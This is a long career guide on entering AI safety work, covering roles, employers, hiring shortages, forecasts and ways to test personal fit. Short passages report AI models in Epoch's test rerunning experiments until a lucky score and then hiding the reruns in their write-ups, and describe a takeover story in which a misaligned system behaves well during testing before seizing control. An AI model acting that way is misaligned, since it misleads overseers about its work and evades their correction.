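# Moving from reading about AI safety to paid research or engineering work

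## Safety jobs, who offers them and which are hard to fill

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of it is technical research and engineering, which includes studying how models behave and why, finding training methods that make them more reliable, and testing whether their safeguards hold. The rest is policy, law, advocacy, funding and running organisations. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards. Newcomers to the technical side now usually enter through a fellowship, a fixed-length programme, usually paid and full-time, in which they do a project supervised by a mentor. The mentor is an experienced researcher who can later vouch for them. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, lasts about three months, and participants who meet a minimum standard can continue for another six or twelve months.

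### What the jobs involve

A research scientist chooses questions, designs experiments and interprets the results. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, the researcher Scott Emmons divides the job into research itself (brainstorming, programming, writing and working with collaborators), reading papers to keep up, administration, and service such as advising undergraduates and reviewing other people's papers. Another researcher in the piece alternates between trying to make progress and asking whether the attempt is working, and warns that writing code can feel productive when it isn't. These accounts predate today's coding agents, but scientists still do this mix of work, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to do next.

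A research engineer builds and runs the code and experiments that the research depends on. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), engineers scale up experiments, automate repeated steps and fix infrastructure so that the whole team works faster. The job overlaps with a research scientist's. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert (2026), UK AISI invites candidates who fit either role or a mix of both, and asks which they lean towards.

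Research managers support other people's research projects. At MATS, they talk to fellows and mentors, comment on draft papers and check that each project has a workable plan, according to its *Research Manager* advert. *What I like about MATS and research management* explains that a mentor there meets each participant for 30 minutes a week by default and discusses only the research, so the manager provides most of the other support. *About my job* describes a senior manager who also has weekly one-to-ones with more junior managers and a weekly meeting where the London team discusses difficult cases with the names removed. The job does not require a career in AI research. MATS also welcomes product and project managers from technology companies, according to its *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)* advert.

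### Who the employers are

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train the most capable models, and their safety teams study those models and try to make them safer. Anthropic describes its researchers as one team working on a few large efforts. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research of any kind made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, well behind sales.

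Nonprofit research groups test models and develop safety methods from outside the AI companies. METR, for example, measures what AI systems can do without human help, studies whether they can evade monitoring, and publishes risk assessments. Government institutes do similar research and report the results to ministers and regulators. UK AISI's *Research Engineer* advert (2026) mentions direct lines to the Prime Minister's office, and the institute offers its researchers access to several frontier models before release. University groups are mostly small teams around one professor, with more freedom to study questions beyond the current generation of models. For-profit startups try to sell safety work as a product or service, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) at Goodfire and security at Gray Swan AI.

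The mix of skills differs a good deal between these employers. Weronika Żurek, who was then on a fellowship for people who build up the field, analysed three years of adverts from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. In Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), the postings run from March 2023 to March 2026, and she could assign 1,700 of them to a type of employer:

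| Employer | Postings | Skills most often wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

One posting can list several skills, so the percentages overlap. UK AISI accounts for 215 of the public postings and Anthropic for 253 of the company ones. Startups have no row because Żurek left many small companies unsorted.

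### How many people work in the field

The latest estimate of the whole field, from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profile and output, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety.

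Readers found that McAleese's list undercounted in some places and overcounted in others. One pointed out that it omitted researchers who work on safety outside organisations that use the label, especially in universities and in China. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one of its members thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. On a second forum, a commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate, which would mean 1,650 to 2,200 people. He replied that part of the revision came from a change in his method, so the correction is rough.

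Counts of safety staff also depend on what counts as safety work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *AI safety 373 people*, a commentary on that column, puts them at 3.4% of staff across four companies and mentions reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI. McAleese had counted 25 there six months earlier, and growth is unlikely to explain the gap. The commentary points out that alignment research, attacking models to find their flaws, content moderation and policy are different jobs, and that Olson doesn't specify which of them she includes.

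### Why organisations lack people and still turn newcomers away

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. His report is a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and draws on fewer conversations about policy than about technical work. Its main finding is that organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and more funding does not raise that limit.

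Most of the organisations in the interviews wait for candidates who need little supervision and can contribute at once, and turn away promising people whom they would have to train. Supervision limits how many juniors a group can take on. For example, a group might have funds for ten more researchers but only two senior staff, who can each supervise three. It can hire six juniors and leave the rest of the money unspent, or wait for people who already work well alone. A few larger organisations had the capacity to take people on, but internal headcount rules stopped them.

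A bad hire also uses up scarce supervision, which is why interviewees relied so heavily on references. They gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship helps because it gives a known researcher several months to watch a newcomer work. However, some interviewees found three months too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or had only done well under close guidance.

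MATS has an interest in this account, because it runs a fellowship and asks for donations to run more of them. Ryan Kidd of MATS reports in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that the programme accepted 27% of would-be mentors for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022. This complicates the account, because plenty of researchers are willing to mentor and the shortage is of people the programme trusts to do it well. MATS was still looking for them in September 2026, when it advertised a post, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), whose holder would headhunt mentors three or four times a year.

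### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Teichman's interviewees did not all want the same kind of researcher. MATS sorts researchers into three types, which it introduced in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) after 31 earlier interviews:

- **Connectors** think up new research directions and link theory to experiment. MATS names Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, as an example.
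- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from each result and choose the next one well. Its main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do useful research but are at their best managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

In 2024 the frontier companies and the smallest nonprofits mostly wanted Iterators. Organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers, because they had outgrown what their founders could manage. Few wanted Connectors, since a small group usually exists to pursue its founder's idea and has little need for a competing one. By late 2025 Iterators were still the most sought after, though most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments.

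A commenter on the 2024 report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because the interviews record what employers would hire for now, and the field might need new directions that no current employer would pay for. MATS thinks that training people who set research agendas may be worth more than training more people to work on existing ones. Its forecasts also deserve some caution, since a reader who asked how the 2024 report had held up was told that MATS had not expressly checked.

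Amplifiers matter to newcomers of every type because they increase the amount of supervision available. In the discussion of the 2024 report, someone replying for MATS estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote there that managers were the team's most important hiring priority, and that the role was hard to fill because it required both management experience in a research or engineering setting and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit for anyone trying to build up the field.

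The late 2025 interviews also showed a difference between two jobs at frontier companies that look alike from outside. Researchers explore and test new safety methods. Production engineers build those methods into the models that customers use, and must make sure that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can practise this work outside the companies, and it requires years of software experience, so the companies fill production posts largely from their own engineering staff. Former fellows have a better chance at the research posts, particularly if they specialise in an area such as evaluations (testing what models can do).

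### Which posts are hardest to fill

For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed what she could find on hiring from roughly the previous three years, collecting her sources in late April 2026. Like MATS, she found that technical research has a strong supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to guide them. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because she draws on Teichman's interviews for this point and says that, outside the section on funders, her review relies heavily on MATS and Kidd. She also cites research by BlueDot, a training organisation, that reached the same conclusion.

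She says research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher. People with security skills are also scarce. Nearly half the company postings in her job-board study asked for information security skills, and she found very few programmes that train people in them. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new one as of early November, M3, which is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

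Generalists run operations, manage programmes, recruit, and organise fellowships. They are in short supply even though many generalist posts draw hundreds of applicants, because almost none of the applicants meet the employer's expectations. An organisation can hire finance or legal professionals who know nothing about AI safety, but programme managers and people in similar posts need to understand the field and share its aims. Żurek writes that employers filling these posts mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without the commitment. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are the scarcest, and a vacancy at that level can stop an organisation from growing.

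Senior posts are hard to fill partly because of how people enter the field. Fellowships teach people about the field and let them prove their commitment, but they mostly select for research skill, so generalists have to rely on personal connections. Senior posts seldom require research skill. Of 349 leadership postings in Żurek's job-board study, 52% called for management and under 9% for research. Employers may also be searching too narrowly. Żurek wrote that there are close to no pools of candidates outside the AI safety community with experience of building up a field. When a reader questioned this, she conceded that such people exist but said employers have no easy way to reach them. Another reader objected that environmental, labour and health movements have tens of thousands of people in such roles, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. If that reader is right, experienced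 organisers from other movements are worth more to the field than one would guess from its job adverts.

Grantmakers, who decide which projects get money, are also few. Żurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 of them worldwide hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. She found so little public information on policy jobs that she called that section her most uncertain. She had been around the field for four months when she published the review, and she asked readers to send corrections.

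### Fellows and advertised openings

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's estimate of everyone working in the field a year earlier, and roughly equal to or above the highest corrected figure. Żurek reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, and Pivotal, which runs one, gives a range of 1 to 5% for programmes like its own. She also found that many take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that too few applicants meet their standard. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes near misses who would have been a good fit and were rejected only for lack of capacity, so the shortage is probably of suitable applicants in some programmes and of places in others.

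Żurek's 3,654 postings come to about 1,200 a year, for jobs of every kind and level. About 520 a year asked for research skills, and a quarter of these also asked for policy skills. McAleese's growth rates imply fewer jobs. At 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, the organisations on his list would add about 130 technical and 150 other jobs in a year, not counting replacements for people who leave. Doubling his headcount to allow for the people he missed would still give fewer than 600 new jobs a year.

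Few advertised posts suit a beginner. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that most openings are for people with one to nine years' experience and that entry-level ones are scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 roles open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. It classed 6%, about four jobs, as open to early-career applicants, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is tiny, but the data comes directly from the employers' hiring systems.

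These figures don't give the odds that a particular fellow will find a job. Some people complete more than one programme in a year and are counted more than once. Others go on to a doctorate or start an organisation, and some have enough experience to apply for senior posts. People who have never done a fellowship also apply for these jobs. The postings figure is also an average over a period of growth, so the years don't match. 80,000 Hours listed 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. If Żurek's data cover the same listings, the monthly figure since the start of 2025 is about 125, or 1,500 a year.

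The number of postings doesn't show how many people were hired, because one listing "might yield one hire or ten or never get filled", according to Denain and Hutcheson. Żurek doubts that repeated or multiple-hire listings distort her totals much. She worries more about jobs that never reach the board, and expects most of them to be senior, so few would suit a newcomer. But if references matter as much as the MATS interviews suggest, some mentors will be hiring their own fellows without advertising, and those jobs won't appear on a job board.

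## Questions about AI risk that decide what work to look for

AI safety has few openings for beginners, and employers usually want applicants to have a more specific reason for applying than general worry about AI. An adviser at 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to be ready to say how fast AI might progress over the next few years, which problems are most pressing as a result, and which organisations have a convincing theory of change (an account of how their work reduces risk). The adviser adds that MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, might expect different answers.

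Employers ask partly because they have little time to supervise. Someone who works with little guidance has to decide what to do next, and will often decide badly if they don't know what the work is for. The organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025 recommended that researchers learn which threats are plausible, which research agendas address them and what each agenda assumes. The 80,000 Hours adviser also mentions promising candidates who lost out because they didn't show that they understood the employer's approach, and says employers look for this in non-research jobs too. Candidates don't have to agree with the employer, since a thoughtful objection also shows that they have their own view.

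The questions that matter for choosing work are cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's decision. For example, whether machines can truly think isn't a crux for someone who would apply to the same places either way.

### How soon will very capable AI arrive?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

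Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects it to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an interview with Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI research without needing more chips, and ten years of progress happens in perhaps six months. Erdil thinks this is 10 to 20% likely within three years, and Kokotajlo over 50%.

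The strongest recent evidence for short AI timelines is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the current speed-up. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) looks at the length of the tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark give tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend benchmark trends, but it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns how fast models improve rather than how much they can already finish alone.

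People who agree on when very capable AI will arrive can still disagree about what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't worried expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Expecting it soon therefore gives them less reason to hurry.

How long to train is the main choice that depends on timing. Suppose someone could either start useful work after six months of preparation, or train for three years and then get twice as much done per year. If AI takes over the work in *T* years, the short route yields *T* − 0.5 years' worth of work and the long route yields 2(*T* − 3), so the long route produces more if *T* is greater than 5.5.

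Most people are unsure of *T*. Someone who thinks two years and ten years equally likely should expect 5.5 years' worth of work from the short route (half of 1.5 plus half of 9.5) and 7 from the long one (half of 0 plus half of 14). An even chance that AI arrives before the training ends therefore doesn't by itself rule out the training. The short route is better only if a year's work matters more than three times as much when AI arrives early. That is plausible, because few people would be ready and companies and governments would be making big decisions quickly. Real training is also less rigid than in this example, since people can usually leave early.

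### Which harms are most likely?

Experts disagree about this too. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven interviewees accepted, to some degree, the standard story of a takeover by a misaligned system, which is one whose goals differ from those of the people running it. In this story, the system behaves well during testing so that people don't change it, and later seizes control because control helps with almost any goal. Two interviewees explicitly rejected the story. Both counts are minimums because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics.

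Kokotajlo still expects misaligned systems to be in control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. He and Erdil also disagree about how well powerful AI systems will treat people and how much we can infer from the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's models.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose. One of the 17 experts worried most about models that anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back. Others worried about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions, which could happen even if every system did what its owner wanted. Misuse could also concentrate power. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, is among those who fear that a few people could seize power with obedient AI systems, because they would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

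The risk that worries someone most affects their choice between interpretability and evaluations. Someone who worries about hidden goals has a strong reason to study what goes on inside models, because a test of behaviour is weak evidence about a model that behaves well only during tests. Evaluations are more relevant to misuse, since they can measure whether a model can help a novice do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold. Someone who worries about concentration of power will find fewer technical posts that fit, so policy is worth considering. Information security helps in all of these cases, since a thief who copies a model escapes the developer's safeguards. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if a company built one soon.

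### Is the bottleneck knowledge or adoption?

If nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, the field needs research. If people know of measures that would help but companies or governments don't use them, the field needs policy work, advocacy and engineers who can build the measures into products.

Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, so on their view the knowledge of how to do it is missing. They call for companies to pause or substantially slow down, rather than for everyone to do research, because they doubt there is time for the research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he also wants a pause, until alignment and security are in a much better state. On these views research and policy depend on each other, and policy is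 more urgent.

David Krueger, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, thinks the underlying problem is that countries and companies coordinate badly. He compares it to climate change, where decades of scientific consensus haven't produced adequate action. OpenAI is more optimistic about research, and argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and defences. If so, people's own technical work might matter less than making sure companies use the results.

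A researcher who decides that adoption is the bottleneck may not be ready for a policy job. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how officials make rules, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. They saw demand for people who combine that experience with a grounding in AI safety. Evaluation jobs fall between technical research and policy, because evaluations give decision-makers something to act on. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If other companies do the same, there will be more demand for people who can judge a company's evidence and explain it to outsiders.

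### Which parts of research will people still do?

MATS's interviewees expected demand for juniors who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They expected strategic judgement, research taste (the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth the time) and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. They also said senior engineers use AI tools much more effectively than juniors, because seniors notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. If they are right, automation makes it harder for beginners to be useful.

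Measurements from late 2026 support the expectation about junior work, at least where someone can define the task clearly. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents now complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

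People also get more done with newer models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

The gain within Anthropic may be much larger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast. But finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so improving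 methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

AI does much worse when it has to decide what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups.

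Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed these reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, the human reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. However, METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's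 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The evidence fits MATS's account fairly well, with two qualifications. First, AI can still struggle to carry out an idea. Epoch also tested newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper, and they still didn't match its result. Fable 5.1 tried the paper's method and gave up after several failed experiments. Second, there is less evidence for the claim about senior engineers, since it comes from interviews, while METR's pilot compared AI models rather than levels of experience. The misleading write-ups in Epoch's test support the claim indirectly, because somebody had to know enough to catch them.

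None of this shows how many junior jobs will disappear. Arvind Narayanan points out that AI now writes almost all the code at many software companies, which still need engineers. He expects AI to take over the tasks people can specify, and people to keep the hard-to-specify work between them. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, but the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, good judgement will be an advantage for only a year or two.

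A newcomer who expects people to keep making the research judgements should practise choosing questions and checking results, and let AI agents do more of the coding. Strong engineers can still use their experience to review what agents produce. Research management and policy also look safer than jobs that consist of implementing other people's specifications. But researchers have usually developed judgement by doing junior work under someone better. If there is less of that work, time with a good mentor becomes more valuable, and a junior post that offers it may be worth taking even if AI will soon do most of the post's tasks.

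### When to defer to experts

A newcomer can't check most of this evidence. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative, so everyone else has to rely on METR's reading. Deferring to METR makes sense here because it has information that others can't get. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations.

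Forecasts deserve less deference, even when they come from people who know the subject well. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that they inferred from METR's report in November. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speed-up, with AI accelerating progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone who defers to a forecast should expect to revise their plans when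 it changes.

The choice of experts also matters. Everyone interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and none of them worked at MIRI. A newcomer who reads only people like these will overestimate how much experts agree. It is better to read one capable person from each side and find where they disagree. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect what work to look for. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge and that the world needs a workable plan either way. Someone who would submit the same applications whether the probability was 15% or 55% doesn't need to settle the question.

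Experts know less about which work suits a particular newcomer, so that part of the decision is harder to leave to them. Some of the 17 experts thought that people in AI safety did too little independent thinking, while a handful thought they spent too much time thinking about how their work might help. Both can be true, and a time limit on reading helps. The 80,000 Hours adviser recommends a couple of dozen hours of basic reading, enough to hold a 30-minute conversation about the main problems and a few possible solutions. More reading probably won't help someone who has been reading for several months without applying for anything or trying a small project.

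### From a view to a shortlist

Half a page is enough for a first attempt. The reader can write down an answer to each crux, with rough probabilities, and the strongest objection to each answer, in words that people who hold the objection would accept. The reader then lists organisations whose theory of change fits the answers, and events that would change the reader's mind. If different answers would lead to the same list of organisations, the reader probably chose the organisations first.

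Two hypothetical software engineers, Ines and Rohan, each have four years' experience and no research publications. Ines thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do most AI research within two years, and otherwise expects it to take about ten. She worries most about misaligned systems, and believes that companies and governments will act only if someone shows them clear evidence. By the earlier arithmetic, she should expect 4.7 years' worth of work from the short route and 5.6 from the long one, so the short route is better if early work matters more than twice as much as later work, which she thinks it does.

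The best objection she can find is Naam's argument that AI does far less in real work than the forecasts imply. If he is right, she will have passed up training that would have made her a better researcher, but engineering experience would still be useful. Her shortlist is METR, UK AISI and an agent-monitoring team at a frontier AI company, if she decides such a job would help. She is applying now for engineering posts and one three-month fellowship. She will reconsider if OpenAI is nowhere near an automated researcher in March 2028. If evaluations keep finding problems and nobody acts on them, she will try to get some government experience and then look for a policy job.

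Rohan also worries about misaligned systems, but he puts only a 15% chance on automation within two years and otherwise expects it in about thirteen. He doubts that behavioural tests can show whether a very capable model is safe, so he thinks the field lacks knowledge. The long route gives him 17 years' worth of work, compared with about 11 for the shorter route, and early work would have to matter about 28 times as much for the shorter route to be better. He looks for two or three years of interpretability training, either in a university group or a junior post at a company such as Goodfire.

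Of the objections, METR's finding about Anthropic bothers him most, because AI might be able to do interpretability research before he finishes training. He decides to follow the tests of open-ended research. If an agent invents a method as good as a human one it has never seen, or the original authors accept an agent's paper, he will stop training and apply for jobs with the skills he has.

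## Cheap tests of fit and how far to trust them

Rohan, the hypothetical engineer considering two or three years of interpretability training, could learn a good deal in a few weekends about whether the work suits him. He should look at whether he does it well, gets better at it quickly, and is willing to keep doing it.

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well you expect to perform, if you work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. It recommends comparing how fast you improve with how fast people with similar experience do, because your rate of improvement probably predicts long-term success better than your current level. This matters for career changers because they nearly always start out behind.

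Willingness is harder to judge early. People often dislike work that they are still bad at, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* points out that enjoyment can follow expertise. Boredom in the first week is therefore weak evidence of a poor fit, but it is a good reason to look elsewhere if it persists once someone is competent. Some aspects of fit only become clear in a real programme. In *How I made my career choices*, a researcher describes spending about a year and a half testing different options, and learning from two fellowships that they burn out easily and need to work at an uneven pace.

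### The ladder

80,000 Hours suggests a "ladder" of tests, in which people start with the cheapest and reconsider after each one. The lowest rungs are reading (2 to 5 hours), a conversation with someone in the field (2 hours), a conversation with a friend who can give an outside view (2 hours), and then three more people in the field and a book or two (20 hours). Only after that does it recommend a project of one to four weeks, and last of all a commitment of 2 to 24 months. For technical safety work, the upper part of the ladder could look like this, with rough hours:

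| Test | Hours | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce one published result | 10–15 (a weekend) | You work out why your numbers differ from the paper's | You can't explain what your own code does |
| Small project of your own | 80 (two weeks full-time) | A result made you change the plan | You spent most of the time reading and setting up |
| Part-time course | 30–100 | Later exercises take you less time than earlier ones | You fall further behind people who started level with you |
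| Project with a researcher's feedback | 130–390 (three months part-time) | You need less correction each month | You get the same correction every week |

The weekend test measures whether someone can get an experiment running and understand it. Failing to match the published number isn't a bad sign in itself, since papers leave out details and some results are wrong. One bad weekend is a reason to try another paper, and three are a reason to practise programming for a while or consider the jobs that don't need it.

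A project of your own also tests what you do when the first plan fails, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. The result doesn't have to be new. People with jobs can spread the 80 hours over ten weeks or more, and a commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* thought most could find four to eight hours a week. Someone who finishes and immediately wants to run a follow-up should continue with research, but someone who enjoyed building the tools and didn't much care about the result should look at engineering jobs first.

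A course is useful for measuring improvement because everyone does the same exercises. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how newcomers should build skills, and they mentioned BlueDot's courses most often (*Survey results*, 2025). But finishing a course is better evidence of interest than of ability, and comparisons with classmates can mislead. Declan McKenna, an iOS engineer, took a two-week course in Oxford and was often the weaker partner in programming exercises. Some of his partners had postgraduate or professional experience of machine learning, so the comparison was weak evidence of how good he could become.

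A longer project with a researcher tests all three parts of fit. It is also the first test in which someone qualified sees how a person works as well as what they produce. SPAR, a part-time programme that McKenna considered, requires 10 to 30 hours a week for three months. If the researcher would happily work with the newcomer again, it is time to apply for full-time programmes and jobs. If the researcher wouldn't, it is worth asking whether a different role would change that.

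80,000 Hours recommends ending the investigation when your best guess stops changing or the time you set aside runs out. You may still feel very unsure at that point.

### Testing for engineering and for choosing questions

Engineering is easier to test than research because code gives feedback within hours. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test that Google DeepMind's safety team once gave for research engineers: anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could add a complex new feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

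Both tests predate today's coding agents, which can write much of this code, so speed is now weaker evidence of fit. Whether someone notices when an agent's result is wrong is more informative. A newcomer can let an agent help with the reproduction, then explain each design choice without its help and spend an hour looking for reasons to distrust the result.

It can take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. A cheaper test is to write down ten possible questions, guess what each experiment would find, and ask a researcher to pick the best two or three and explain why. Repeating this a few months later shows whether the newcomer's choices have moved closer to the researcher's. MATS has a short version in its selection process. Nearly 400 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort evaluated a hypothetical research direction, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste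 work test predict rankings?*

A single researcher's opinion of an idea is weak evidence. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with six months' to four years' experience scored AI-written research proposals, with four of them judging each one. When they judged alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement reached 68% only when the judge had discussed the proposals with a colleague and felt strongly confident. When such a judge scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart on a five-point scale, others agreed 83% of the time, though there were only 19 such comparisons. One lukewarm reaction to an idea is therefore no reason to give up research. If several confident people independently find the same serious flaw, that is a reason to drop the idea. It is a reason to doubt the fit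 of the person who proposed the idea only if it keeps happening after months of feedback.

McKenna's tests suggested that engineering suited him. He spent a week preparing for two fellowships' timed coding assessments but did much worse than he expected, because he was new to Python and made mistakes when working fast. Several other programmes had him write essays about papers, and he disliked all but one of these. He stopped applying for fellowships to leave time for projects. Later, as he describes in *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, he added a test of models' moral reasoning to Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, and the maintainers accepted his work within three weeks. He called it his most promising test so far for ability, and he enjoyed it more than any other project since he began changing careers.

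The accepted evaluation is good evidence that he can do this kind of engineering, although he suspects creating an evaluation is one of the easier tasks. His case against doing research himself is weaker, because writing an essay about someone else's paper is only a small part of research, and he doesn't describe choosing a question and running experiments to answer it.

### How noisy early judgements are

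An appendix to Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) contains the best-known data on early judgements. An anonymous senior researcher listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed at the time of writing, often after looking up what the person had done since. For the 60 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety at the first meeting, the average change was 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

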